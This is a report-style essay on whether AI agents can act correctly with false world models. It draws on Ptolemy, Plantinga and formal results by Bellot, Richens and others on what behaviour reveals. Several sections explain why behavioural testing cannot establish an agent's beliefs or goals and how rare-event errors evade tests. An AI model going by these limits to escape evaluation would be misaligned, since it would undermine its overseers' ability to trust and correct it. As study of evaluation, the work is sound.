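# Can AI systems behave correctly while holding badly wrong world models?

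## Behaviour, beliefs and world models

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do the right thing while its picture of the world is wrong. A navigation program may give good directions from a faulty map, and a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request only because it mistakes the request for a test. Researchers use the term world model for a system's internal representation of the states of its environment and how those states change. Correct behaviour means actions that meet the standard of the task and cause no harm, whatever the reasons behind them. Developers mostly check a system by watching what it does in conditions they can arrange, so a system with a wrong world model may pass every check. The practical question is whether such a system still deserves trust when conditions differ.

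Claudius Ptolemy's system of astronomy, worked out in the second century, gave astronomers useful predictions for 1,400 years from a badly wrong world model. *The case of early Copernicanism* (Crupi, 2023) lists its core claims: the Earth is at rest, and the sphere of the stars, the Sun, the Moon and the planets all turn around it. Of these, only the Moon actually circles the Earth. To match the uneven speeds that observers recorded, Ptolemy set each planet's main circle slightly off-centre from the Earth and made the motion along it look uniform from a third point, the equant, on the far side of the circle's centre.

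The equant worked even though no force or body sits there, and *Astronomia Ova* (Moore, Smith and Mertens, 2026) explains why. A planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two foci. Seen from the other, empty focus, the planet's angular speed is almost constant. The ratio of its slowest to its fastest value is 1 − ε², where ε is the eccentricity, a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle. For Mars ε is 0.09, so the two speeds differ by less than one per cent. Ptolemy's equant, the point about which he made the angular speed exactly constant, is very close to this empty focus.

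How well Ptolemy's system predicted positions depends on the planet and on who did the computing. Johannes Kepler found that the theory placed Mars within 8 arcminutes of its true position, about a quarter of the Moon's width. That was accurate enough for antiquity, but not to match Tycho Brahe's observations, which were accurate to 1 or 2 arcminutes. The tables astronomers used were much less accurate. An essay in the science review Inference collects the comparisons in Brahe's notebooks from 1564 to 1601. The Ptolemaic predictions in them were mostly within 20 arcminutes of Brahe's observations for the Sun, but were off by as much as five degrees for Mars.

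Ptolemy designed his lunar model to give the Moon's position in the sky, and it did so tolerably well. But as Krisciunas (2010) points out in *Determining the Eccentricity of the Moon’s Orbit without a Telescope*, the same geometry implies that the Moon's distance varies between 33.55 and 64.17 Earth radii, so the Moon should look nearly twice as wide at some times as at others. Its apparent width varies only from 29.4 to 33.5 arcminutes, and any serious observer would have known that the range was small. Astronomers kept the model because they wanted it for predicting positions, and no number of position checks could have exposed the error about distance.

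Keyon Vafa, who studies world models in AI, makes a similar point about Kepler and Newton in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025). He says both had models that worked well on one task, and Newton's ideas also carried over to new ones.

### World models, built in and implicit

The idea of a world model is older than modern AI. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind carries "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. The term still has no single agreed definition, as Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, notes, but a workable one has two parts. The first is a map from observations to states: from everything the system has observed so far, it forms an estimate *s* of how things stand. The second is a rule for change, which gives the next state from the present state and the action *a* that the system takes:

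*s*(t+1) = *f*( *s*(t), *a*(t) )

In chess, the moves so far (the observations) determine the position on the board (the state), and that position and the next move determine the next position (the dynamics). The survey *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) uses the same division. The state need not copy the environment. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), stresses that the aim is a state that makes future outcomes predictable, rather than one that reconstructs every observation.

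Models of the same thing can differ greatly in the questions they can be used to answer. Mitchell describes a ranking by Jacob Andreas of MIT that uses the solar system as its example. A lookup table, which holds stored answers to a fixed set of questions, ranks lowest. Next is a map, which shows which planet lies nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows the planets' relative positions at other times. Only a simulator that includes gravity can predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Ptolemy's system belongs with the orrery because it describes how the planets move without including what causes the motion.

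In some AI systems, the designers build in the world model. They may write it themselves, as when they give a game-playing program the rules of chess, or they may train a separate module to predict what follows from each action. The program then plans by trying out sequences of actions inside the model, comparing the predicted outcomes and carrying out the most promising sequence. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) observes that it is clear where such a model is located. The model may still be wrong, and its errors carry over into the plans.

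Other networks learn only to produce the right output, and any world model in them is implicit. Li and colleagues propose that a network contains a world model if some simple function can recover a state of the world from the network's internal activity, and that the model is causal if the output depends on it. They leave the rule for how states change to later work, so their test covers only the first half of the definition above. Accurate output alone does not show that a network has a world model. A program with a big enough table of move sequences could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, but calling that table a model of the game would explain nothing.

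One of their examples shows how a network can form an implicit model without being trained to. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found in it a single unit whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote favourable text when they held that unit at one value and unfavourable text when they held it at another.

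Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, are first trained on the same kind of task. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole body of text. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes whole answers or carries out tasks. Each attempt gets a score from human raters, from a model trained to imitate them, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

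Both stages grade the network's output and don't normally check its implicit picture of the world against the world itself, so an accurate picture forms only so far as it improves the output. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. A network can produce good output without an accurate picture of the world. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding of the world* (2024) reports that researchers built a network that gives near-perfect driving directions in New York City without an accurate internal map of it.

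The situations a system meets in training, and how often it meets each, make up its training distribution. A distribution shift occurs when the situations it meets in use differ from those in training or testing. The difference can be very slight. Mitchell describes a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout skilfully. In the game, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bats a ball at bricks. When researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels, which would hardly affect most human players, the network's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned pixel patterns specific to the original screen and had no general concept of a paddle.

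### What a machine's belief is

A machine's belief is a claim about the world that its world model implies and that helps predict what the machine will do. Li and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by a simplified floor plan. Saying that this robot believes there is a wall ahead means that its floor plan has a wall there and that the robot will turn.

Both halves of the definition matter. A network may carry information that a researcher can easily read off but that has no effect on its output, because no later step of the computation uses it. One right answer also establishes little. *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* describes how GPT-2, an early language model, named Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* with a probability of 83.4 per cent. Something in its weights favoured that answer, but a child who has memorised the line for a test can give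 it too. To conclude that either knows who Darwin was, one would want evidence that they use the same information to answer other questions.

A language model's statements are therefore behaviour, not beliefs, and they may disagree with what the model's internal activity implies.

This definition is functionalist because it identifies a belief by its role in the system, regardless of any inner experience. It doesn't settle whether machines have minds. Readers who think "belief" is too generous a word for a machine can treat it as shorthand for a longer description of states and outputs. The shorthand is justified only if it predicts behaviour, and researchers have begun to measure how well it does.

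### Five ways to be wrong

World models go wrong, or seem to, in ways that call for different remedies:

- The model is too coarse. The vacuum cleaner's floor plan is enough to steer by, but it has no place for a sock on the carpet.
- The model is internally inconsistent. A network that learned the board game Othello tracks the board with many small local rules, some of which contradict one another.
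- The model is false about a fact. A delivery robot's map shows a bridge that the city pulled down last year.
- The model is false about the system's own situation. An AI agent takes a company's live customer database for a practice copy.
- The model is accurate, but its concepts are not the ones people use. The Othello network records squares as "mine" and "yours", where a human player would think of black and white.

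Both Othello examples come from Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). The contradictions do that network surprisingly little harm because, although any one rule can fail, so many bear on each square that their combined effect is almost always right. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* similarly describes language models as holding many partial models, of physics, of fiction, of different kinds of people, with nothing that makes them agree. The context determines which one shapes the answer. People switch models too (a biologist thinking about hormones does not start from quantum physics), but they usually have some idea which one suits the problem. An inconsistent model is worse than a plainly false one in that its errors can be harder to predict. A robot with the demolished bridge on its map will go wrong at the bridge every time, so people can learn to expect the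 error, but a system with conflicting partial models may make an error with one wording of a request and not with another.

The "mine" and "yours" case should not be counted among the false models, because everything the network represents about the board is true. Anyone who knows which player moved last can translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white and back without losing information, and both descriptions allow exactly the same legal moves. Such a model is idiosyncratic, because it describes the world differently from how the people who inspect it usually do. A researcher who looks only for black and white may therefore conclude that the network has no clear picture of the board.

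Ptolemy's astronomy contains both a choice of viewpoint and a factual error. He measured angles from the Earth, as amateur astronomers with telescopes still do. He also calculated that the Moon comes as close as 33.55 Earth radii, which is wrong however it is described.

### Competence and safety

Correct behaviour, as defined above, requires both competence and safety. Competence is how well a system meets the standard of its task. Researchers often measure a lack of competence as regret, the gap between the results a system gets and the best results it could have got. Safety is the absence of harm. A false belief can reduce either one without affecting the other.

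If the vacuum cleaner's floor plan has a wall where the staircase begins, the robot will leave a strip of dust along the top step but never fall down the stairs. Its false belief makes it clean slightly worse without making it unsafe. The agent with the customer database can be highly competent and still cause harm. Asked to try out a script that deletes old records, it may write an excellent script, run it without errors and destroy data that the company needed, solely because it has a false belief about where it is working. A less skilled agent, whose script crashed on the first line, would have done less damage.

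The direction of the error also matters. An agent that mistakes a practice copy for the live database will ask for confirmation it does not need and make backups nobody will use, which wastes time but loses no records.

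## Why the same correct behaviour fits many different world models

An agent's actions depend on what it wants as well as what it believes, so a mistake in one can cancel a mistake in the other. Suppose one person puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent and would pay £10 to avoid a soaking, while another puts it at 40 per cent and would pay only £5. Both will carry an umbrella whenever they would pay less than £2 to avoid carrying it, because 0.2 × 10 and 0.4 × 5 both equal 2. Nobody could tell from their umbrella-carrying on such days which of them is right about the rain. If a storm then breaks and both become certain of rain, the first person's limit rises to £10 and the second's to only £5, so they may behave differently.

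### Errors that cancel

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Alvin Plantinga takes this idea much further with a prehistoric man called Paul. Paul rightly runs away from a hungry tiger, but different combinations of beliefs and desires could produce exactly the same behaviour. He may want to be eaten, but run off to look for a better tiger because he thinks this one is unlikely to eat him. He may think the tiger is a big friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that the best way to pet it is to run away from it. Or he may think the tiger is the starting signal for a race he wants to win.

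The example of Paul is one step in Plantinga's argument against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps creatures survive and reproduce, and true beliefs affect survival only through behaviour. Plantinga argues that many combinations of false belief and desire would produce the same useful behaviour, so anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution should think it improbable that human faculties are reliable, or at best be unable to estimate the probability. That person then has a reason to doubt every belief those faculties produce, including the belief in naturalism and evolution.

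Critics can accept the tiger case and still dispute how much follows from it. In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober (1998) object that selection acts only on variants that actually occur. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun. Similarly, Paul's odd beliefs are conceivable, but that doesn't show that any of our ancestors held them. Plantinga (2003) replied in *Probability and defeaters*, where he conceded an error in a preliminary version of his argument but maintained that the main one was unaffected.

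In *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, Law (2009) grants that evolution could pair one false belief with a desire that makes it harmless, but denies that any fixed set of desires could do the same for an unreliable way of forming beliefs. He imagines a hominid who always concludes the opposite of what experience suggests. Seeing that others eat and live, the hominid concludes that eating will kill him. If he also wants to die, he eats, and the false belief does no harm. But he also sees that those who hunt and forage get food, and concludes that he will get food only if he stays at home. The same desire to die then leads him to stay at home to get food, and he starves.

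One of Plantinga's own examples largely escapes this reply. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Plantinga (2000) describes a tribe whose members think that everything is a witch. They correctly distinguish the witches that are good to eat from the witches that will eat them. Their beliefs are all false, yet they cope with new situations as well as anyone. One could object that these beliefs are loosely accurate. Plantinga answers that one can devise stranger schemes that guide behaviour equally well and are not even loosely accurate. But the objection has force under this report's definition of belief, because the word "witch" in the tribe's beliefs doesn't help predict what its members will do. Without it, the tribe has an accurate model in unusual terms, much like the Othello network's "mine" and "yours".

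Both replies also apply to AI. Training, too, selects only among the networks it reaches, so the fact that countless bizarre models fit a system's behaviour doesn't make it likely that the system has one. And if Law is right, varied tests will expose an unreliable way of forming beliefs that repeating one test many times would not.

### What a planner can afford to get wrong

An agent can also do well with errors that nothing cancels, provided that they never affect its decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors these are for agents that plan inside a learned world model. Such an agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting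 for less. A planner typically finds these values by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update, which replaces its current estimate *v* of each state's value:

new *v*(*s*) = average of [ *r* + γ · *v*(*s′*) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The average is over the actions the policy might choose and the next states the world model predicts.

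The world model affects the plan only through this average. Grimm and colleagues therefore call two models value equivalent if they give the same updates for every policy and value estimate in a chosen set. If that set contains everything the planner will use, the planner will produce the same plan with either model.

Suppose a corridor leads, with equal chances, to a room worth 0 or a room worth 10. A model in which the corridor always leads to a third room, worth 5, gives the same average. A robot with this model is wrong about where the corridor leads, but it makes the same decision about taking it as a robot with a perfect model would. If its owner then changes the task so that the third room is worth 9, the robot will value the corridor at 9, even though it is still worth 5 on average.

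Many wrong models can pass this test. Describing how an environment with 100 states and 4 actions changes takes 39,600 independent numbers. If the planner uses four suitably different policies and ten independent value estimates, up to 36,000 of those numbers can remain free under the bound that Grimm and colleagues prove. Each further independent policy or estimate lowers the bound. With four policies and 100 independent estimates, it reaches zero and only the true model passes.

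A less faithful model can even produce better behaviour. Grimm and colleagues gathered data by taking random actions in three small test problems: moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained models of limited size on this data, some to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to give the right updates. Agents that planned with the second kind generally did better in the actual environments, especially when the models were smallest. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that standard methods ignore what the planner will use the model for, and so may waste effort on irrelevant detail.

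Fitelson and Sober could doubt that Paul's strange beliefs were ever available for evolution to select, but developers build models of this kind on purpose. Grimm and colleagues interpret the game-playing program MuZero as one example.

### What an observer can know

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer who can watch an agent but not look inside it can work out about what the agent will do once something changes. The paper makes the observer's job fairly easy by assuming that the observer has unlimited data from training and knows what followed from each available action, including how well it served the agent's goal.

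Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's world model as a structural causal model, which computes each variable from other variables and from hidden background factors. Such a model can also predict what happens when someone sets a variable by hand. The agent picks the action with the best expected result according to its own model.

They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that for every available action, its model gives the same probabilities for everything observable as the training environment does. A grounded agent is never wrong about what its actions lead to in training, but it may be wrong about why.

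An agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some other action is better in every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one. With only two actions, the two definitions are equivalent.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its patients come in five equally common types, which stand for differences, such as fitness or attitudes to health, that neither the AI nor the observer can see. Blood pressure takes the value 0 or 1. The table shows the true causal model and a rival that the AI might have learned instead. Each pair gives the result of treatment 0 and then of treatment 1.

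| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Results in training (both models) | Pressure fixed at 1, true model | Pressure fixed at 1, rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
| 2 | 0 | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | 0 | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | 1 | works / works | works / works | works / works |
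| 5 | 0 | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The two models agree on every patient in training, so no amount of training data could distinguish them. An AI with either model correctly chooses treatment 1, which works for 60% of patients, compared with 40% for treatment 0.

The hospital then uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. This changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, so the models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5. In reality, treatment 1 now has a success rate of 0.8 and treatment 0 has a success rate of 0.2. In the rival model, the rates are 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. An AI that holds the rival model made the best choice throughout training, but it now switches to treatment 0 and has a success rate of 0.2 instead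 of 0.8, a regret of 0.6.

The training patients whose blood pressure was 1 to begin with all belong to types 1 and 4, so they may not respond to treatment the way other people would after a drug changed their blood pressure. The observer therefore can't rely on the fact that treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 for only half.

### When behaviour rules an action out

The first theorem in the paper gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action. It covers changes that fix a variable *Z* at a known value *z*, as the second drug does. The agent may also see some facts about the case before it acts, which make up the context *c*. For each action, three quantities from training matter:

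- *p* is the share of cases in which *Z* already had the value *z*.
- *q* is the share in which *Z* had that value and the context was *c*.
- *m* is the average result, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the cases that *q* counts.

After the change, the expected result of the action in any grounded model lies between these two limits:

lowest = *m* · *q* / (*q* + 1 − *p*)

highest = (*m* · *q* + 1 − *p*) / (*q* + 1 − *p*)

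The observer can rule out an action if and only if its highest expected result is below the lowest expected result of some other action.

These limits come from assuming the best and the worst about everything training leaves open. Fixing *Z* at *z* doesn't change the cases where *Z* already had that value, and a grounded agent is right about those. The training data don't show what happens to the remaining share, 1 − *p*, when someone changes *Z*, so the agent's beliefs about those cases are untested. A model can fit all the data whether it has all of them succeed or all of them fail. The denominator of each fraction allows for the possibility that all of them would also show the context *c*. If the ranges for two actions overlap, there are always two models that fit the data and disagree about which action is better.

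The medical AI has no information about its patients before it chooses a treatment, so *q* equals *p*. Both are 0.4, and the denominator is 1. Treatment 1 has an *m* of 1 and a range from 0.4 to 1. Treatment 0 has an *m* of 0.5 and a range from 0.2 to 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The rival model is the extreme case, with treatment 1 at the bottom of its range and treatment 0 at the top of its range.

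The result would be different if a blood pressure of 1 had been more common. When there is no context and the treatment doesn't affect *Z*, the observer can rule out the worse treatment if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the gap between the two treatments' success rates among patients who already had the value *z*. In the example *g* is 0.5, so more than two-thirds of the training patients would need to have had a pressure of 1. If *g* were only 0.1, the share would need to be more than ten in eleven. When a change makes one situation universal, past behaviour is therefore a good guide if that situation was already common and a poor one if it was rare.

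The theorem is somewhat reassuring for anyone deciding whether to trust an agent. The real environment is one of the models that fit the data, so any action the observer can rule out really is worse. If there are two actions and the observer can predict the agent's choice by ruling one out, the agent will choose the better action, whichever of the possible world models it has.

Experience in more than one environment narrows the ranges. For example, if a change will fix both blood pressure and diet, it helps to know that the agent is also grounded in a trial that fixed diet alone. Other theorems go further, showing that a causal model can be recovered from competence across many environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer and the agent know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the agent did in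 training.

Partial knowledge of the change helps a little. Suppose the hospital moves the AI to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training, and nobody knows what causes the difference. For a patient with a pressure of 1, the data are consistent with models in which treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.55, and the bound on how much better it could be is 1. With the second drug, the corresponding figures were 0.4 and 0.8.

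### How much depends on the assumptions

Real agents will seldom be perfectly grounded, and Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption. If the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation (a measure of the distance between two distributions), treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by 0.55 in the agent's model, instead of 0.4. An agent may also have learned a goal that only resembles the intended one. If it counts at least 90 per cent of real successes as successes, the figure is 0.64. If nothing connects its goal to the intended one, the figure is 1 and its behaviour in training is no guide at all. As in the umbrella problem, an observer who is unsure what the agent wants learns less about what it believes.

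Knowledge of how the environment works can narrow the ranges again. For instance, if an observer knows that a measured variable accounts for the whole link between blood pressure and hidden differences among patients, they can rule out some models that the data alone would allow.

Other limits are harder to remove. The theorems assume a consistent causal model without feedback loops, which may not suit a system whose actions keep changing the conditions it responds to. They also assume that the agent always aims for the best expected result, but developers may train a system never to take certain actions, however good the result.

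Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour even when every assumption holds. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes its decision is fair, meaning that the result for a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group. When results are scored from 0 to 1, the differences between groups that the agent could believe in, given its behaviour, always span a range one unit wide. That range always includes zero, which means perfectly fair. An observer can therefore never establish from behaviour alone that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are even roughly fair.

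## When competence requires an accurate world model

An agent can do well in one environment with any of many different world models, but fewer models allow wider competence. Several theorems show that if an agent copes with enough different changes to its environment, or reaches enough different goals, its choices must contain accurate information about how that environment works.

The best-known early result of this kind is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the proof establishes much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic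 policy, which always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby count this policy as the model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic. If a tank stays level whenever its valve is shut, a valve that has rusted shut regulates the tank perfectly but carries no information about it.

Later theorems avoid this problem by requiring success in situations that call for different actions.

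### Coping with many changes

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision, such as a prediction or a diagnosis, after observing part of its environment. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Each distribution shift alters one or more variables from outside, for instance by holding one at a fixed value. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

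Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under every such shift and every random mixture of shifts, anyone who knows its decisions can work out the network's arrows and probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's results.

For example, suppose an agent predicts whether a machine will fail, without seeing the machine. With probability *q*, an engineer overheats it. Otherwise the engineer repairs it so that it can't fail. If overheated machines fail with probability *p*, the overall chance of failure is *q* · *p*, and the best prediction changes from "works" to "fails" when this passes 0.5. If the agent's prediction changes at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.8. The engineer can then repeat this, cooling the machine instead of overheating it. If cooled machines fail with the same probability, temperature doesn't cause the failures, however closely the two are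 correlated.

An agent with a little regret may change its prediction slightly too early or too late, which leaves a range of possible values for *p*. Richens and Everitt show that when regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. Weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret under these shifts.

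The medical AI with the rival model would have failed this test, because its regret under the second drug would have exposed its error.

The theorem has exceptions, but only finely tuned ones. For example, a variable that changes the spread of the results but not their average never affects the best decision. More seriously, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that determine its results. This excludes most agents that act over time, though *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have extended the theorem to sequences of decisions.

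### Reaching many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. From a given state, each action has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. This assumption is standard, but it excludes irreversible accidents.

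A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out a repair step by step or by finding an engineer.

An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 50 per cent of the time.

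The main theorem is that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability *p* in the environment, with

error ≤ √[ 2 · *p* · (1 − *p*) / ( (*n* − 1) · (1 − δ) ) ]

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a warehouse robot that grabs a wet box keeps hold of it with probability 0.3. To meet its goal, the robot must either press a green button and then keep hold of the box at most *k* times in 50 attempts, or press a red button and then keep hold of it more than *k* times. The first button it presses shows which alternative it is pursuing.

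When *k* is 0, red is the better choice, and when *k* is 50, green is certain to succeed. A perfect robot switches from red to green at *k* = 15, because the chance of at most 14 successes is 0.45 and the chance of at most 15 is 0.57. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the switching point and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.29. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 might switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate would be between 0.27 and 0.31. The researcher doesn't need to look inside the robot or watch it grab a box. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities.

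Each attempt has two sub-goals (going to the box and grabbing it, then getting the required outcome), and the button adds one more, so 50 attempts give a depth of 101. At that depth, with δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the estimate of a transition probability of 0.5 is off by at most about 0.075.

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, the bound for the same transition falls from 0.22 at a depth of 101 to 0.022 at a depth of 10,001. An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on all goals of that depth must have a policy that contains very accurate information.

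### Rare events

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. The table gives the bound for four transition probabilities, with δ = 0.1 throughout.

| True probability | Bound on error at depth 101 | Bound as a share of the true probability | Depth that guarantees an error within a tenth of the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% | about 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% | about 2,000 |
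| 0.01 | 0.015 | 150% | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 470% | about 220,000 |

For an event with probability 0.001, the bound is nearly five times the true value, because the either-or goals cannot distinguish probabilities this small in 50 attempts. Such an event has a 95 per cent chance of never happening in that many attempts, and an event with probability 0.01 has a 60 per cent chance. A robot that believed the probability was 0.001, 0.01 or zero would therefore press the same button for every value of *k*, and the procedure would estimate zero in all three cases.

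This matters for safety because many serious accidents are rare. A robot could pass all of these tests with a world model that treats a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents that each failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. They trained these agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The procedure still worked fairly well. When its precision parameter was set to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover such a model from behaviour, but not that an agent without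 a built-in model would form one.

### One step, or one task

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. The agent's policy therefore puts no limit on any single transition probability, and the agent need not have learned a model.

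This argument depends on an environment in which the agent's choice makes no difference. In most environments, even an agent that looks only one step ahead reveals something about the environment by its choices. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the environment and then learns which policy is best for a single reward function. With *N* states and *M* actions, the observer gains exactly *N* · log₂ *M* bits of information.

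The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best. Each of the *M* to the power *N* policies is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is best rules out every environment outside its share. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. It also holds for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided it might start in any state.

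For 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives 46 bits. Describing how that environment changes takes 1,900 independent numbers, so the observer gains about a fortieth of a bit for each. Writing down one of five actions for each of 20 states takes the same 46 bits, so an agent could be optimal at its one task while containing only a list of actions. Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent is optimal, has no memory and never chooses at random. It is still not known how much information an imperfect policy carries.

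### Agents that gamble and agents that see only part of the world

Few real agents are reliable at every goal in a large set, and many choose partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret, and allows for random choices and incomplete observations.

Nayebi turns each goal into a bet on whether an event will happen. Let *m* be the distance between the event's probability and 0.5, and let *w* be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. As a share of the best achievable success rate, the agent's regret is

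regret = *w* · 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

An agent that always bets against an event loses 75 per cent of the success it could have had if the event's probability is 0.8, but only 4 per cent if it is 0.51. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually be right when there is a clear favourite, but it may often be wrong when the odds are nearly even. Nayebi shows that low average regret is still enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately when the agent can see the full state. The average error shrinks as the goals get longer, down to a level set by the agent's average regret.

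An agent that sees only part of its environment also needs memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but one leads to a staircase 80 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent. An agent whose memory is the same in both corridors must bet the same way in both, so it makes the worse bet in one. Nayebi proves that, with odds like these, average regret is at least 0.375 times the share of cases in which the agent's memory confuses two such situations.

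Good bets don't reveal what probabilities the agent would assign, because the best bet is the same whether an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which the best bet on every possible test is the same although some of the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, one can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary those odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that has no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

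Whether competence requires a world model also depends on what the goals refer to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment, if they fail less than half the time. But the goals must refer to the true states of the environment. If they refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may know nothing about the states behind its observations, as in the extreme case where every state looks the same to it.

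In the two theorems from Richens and his co-authors, the agent receives a description of its goal or of the shift, and the researcher recovers the model by varying that description. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that gets no such description and sees only its own history, so any information it has about what has changed must be in its memory.

### Accurate only where it counts

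The theorems also imply that if a model is badly wrong about something that the full set of goals or shifts depends on, the agent must fail somewhere in that set, as the New York driving network does when detours block its usual routes. They don't imply failure anywhere else. As Nayebi observes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must tell apart situations that its goals never test.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that any agent in a large environment normally knows some parts of it better than others. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and considers only its goal and its current state, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on goals of some length. They therefore certify the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition.

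One experiment used a maze of 625 cells, with a key and a door at certified points and a pen and paper at points that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by nearly the best route. When its task was to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. Certification compares the agent's implied probability with the true one, or a good estimate of it, so it works only where the tester already knows how the environment behaves.

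Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, similarly conclude that agents need a partial world model to succeed at carrying out instructions in ordinary language, such as "pick up a block". This model covers the actions that can achieve the intended result.

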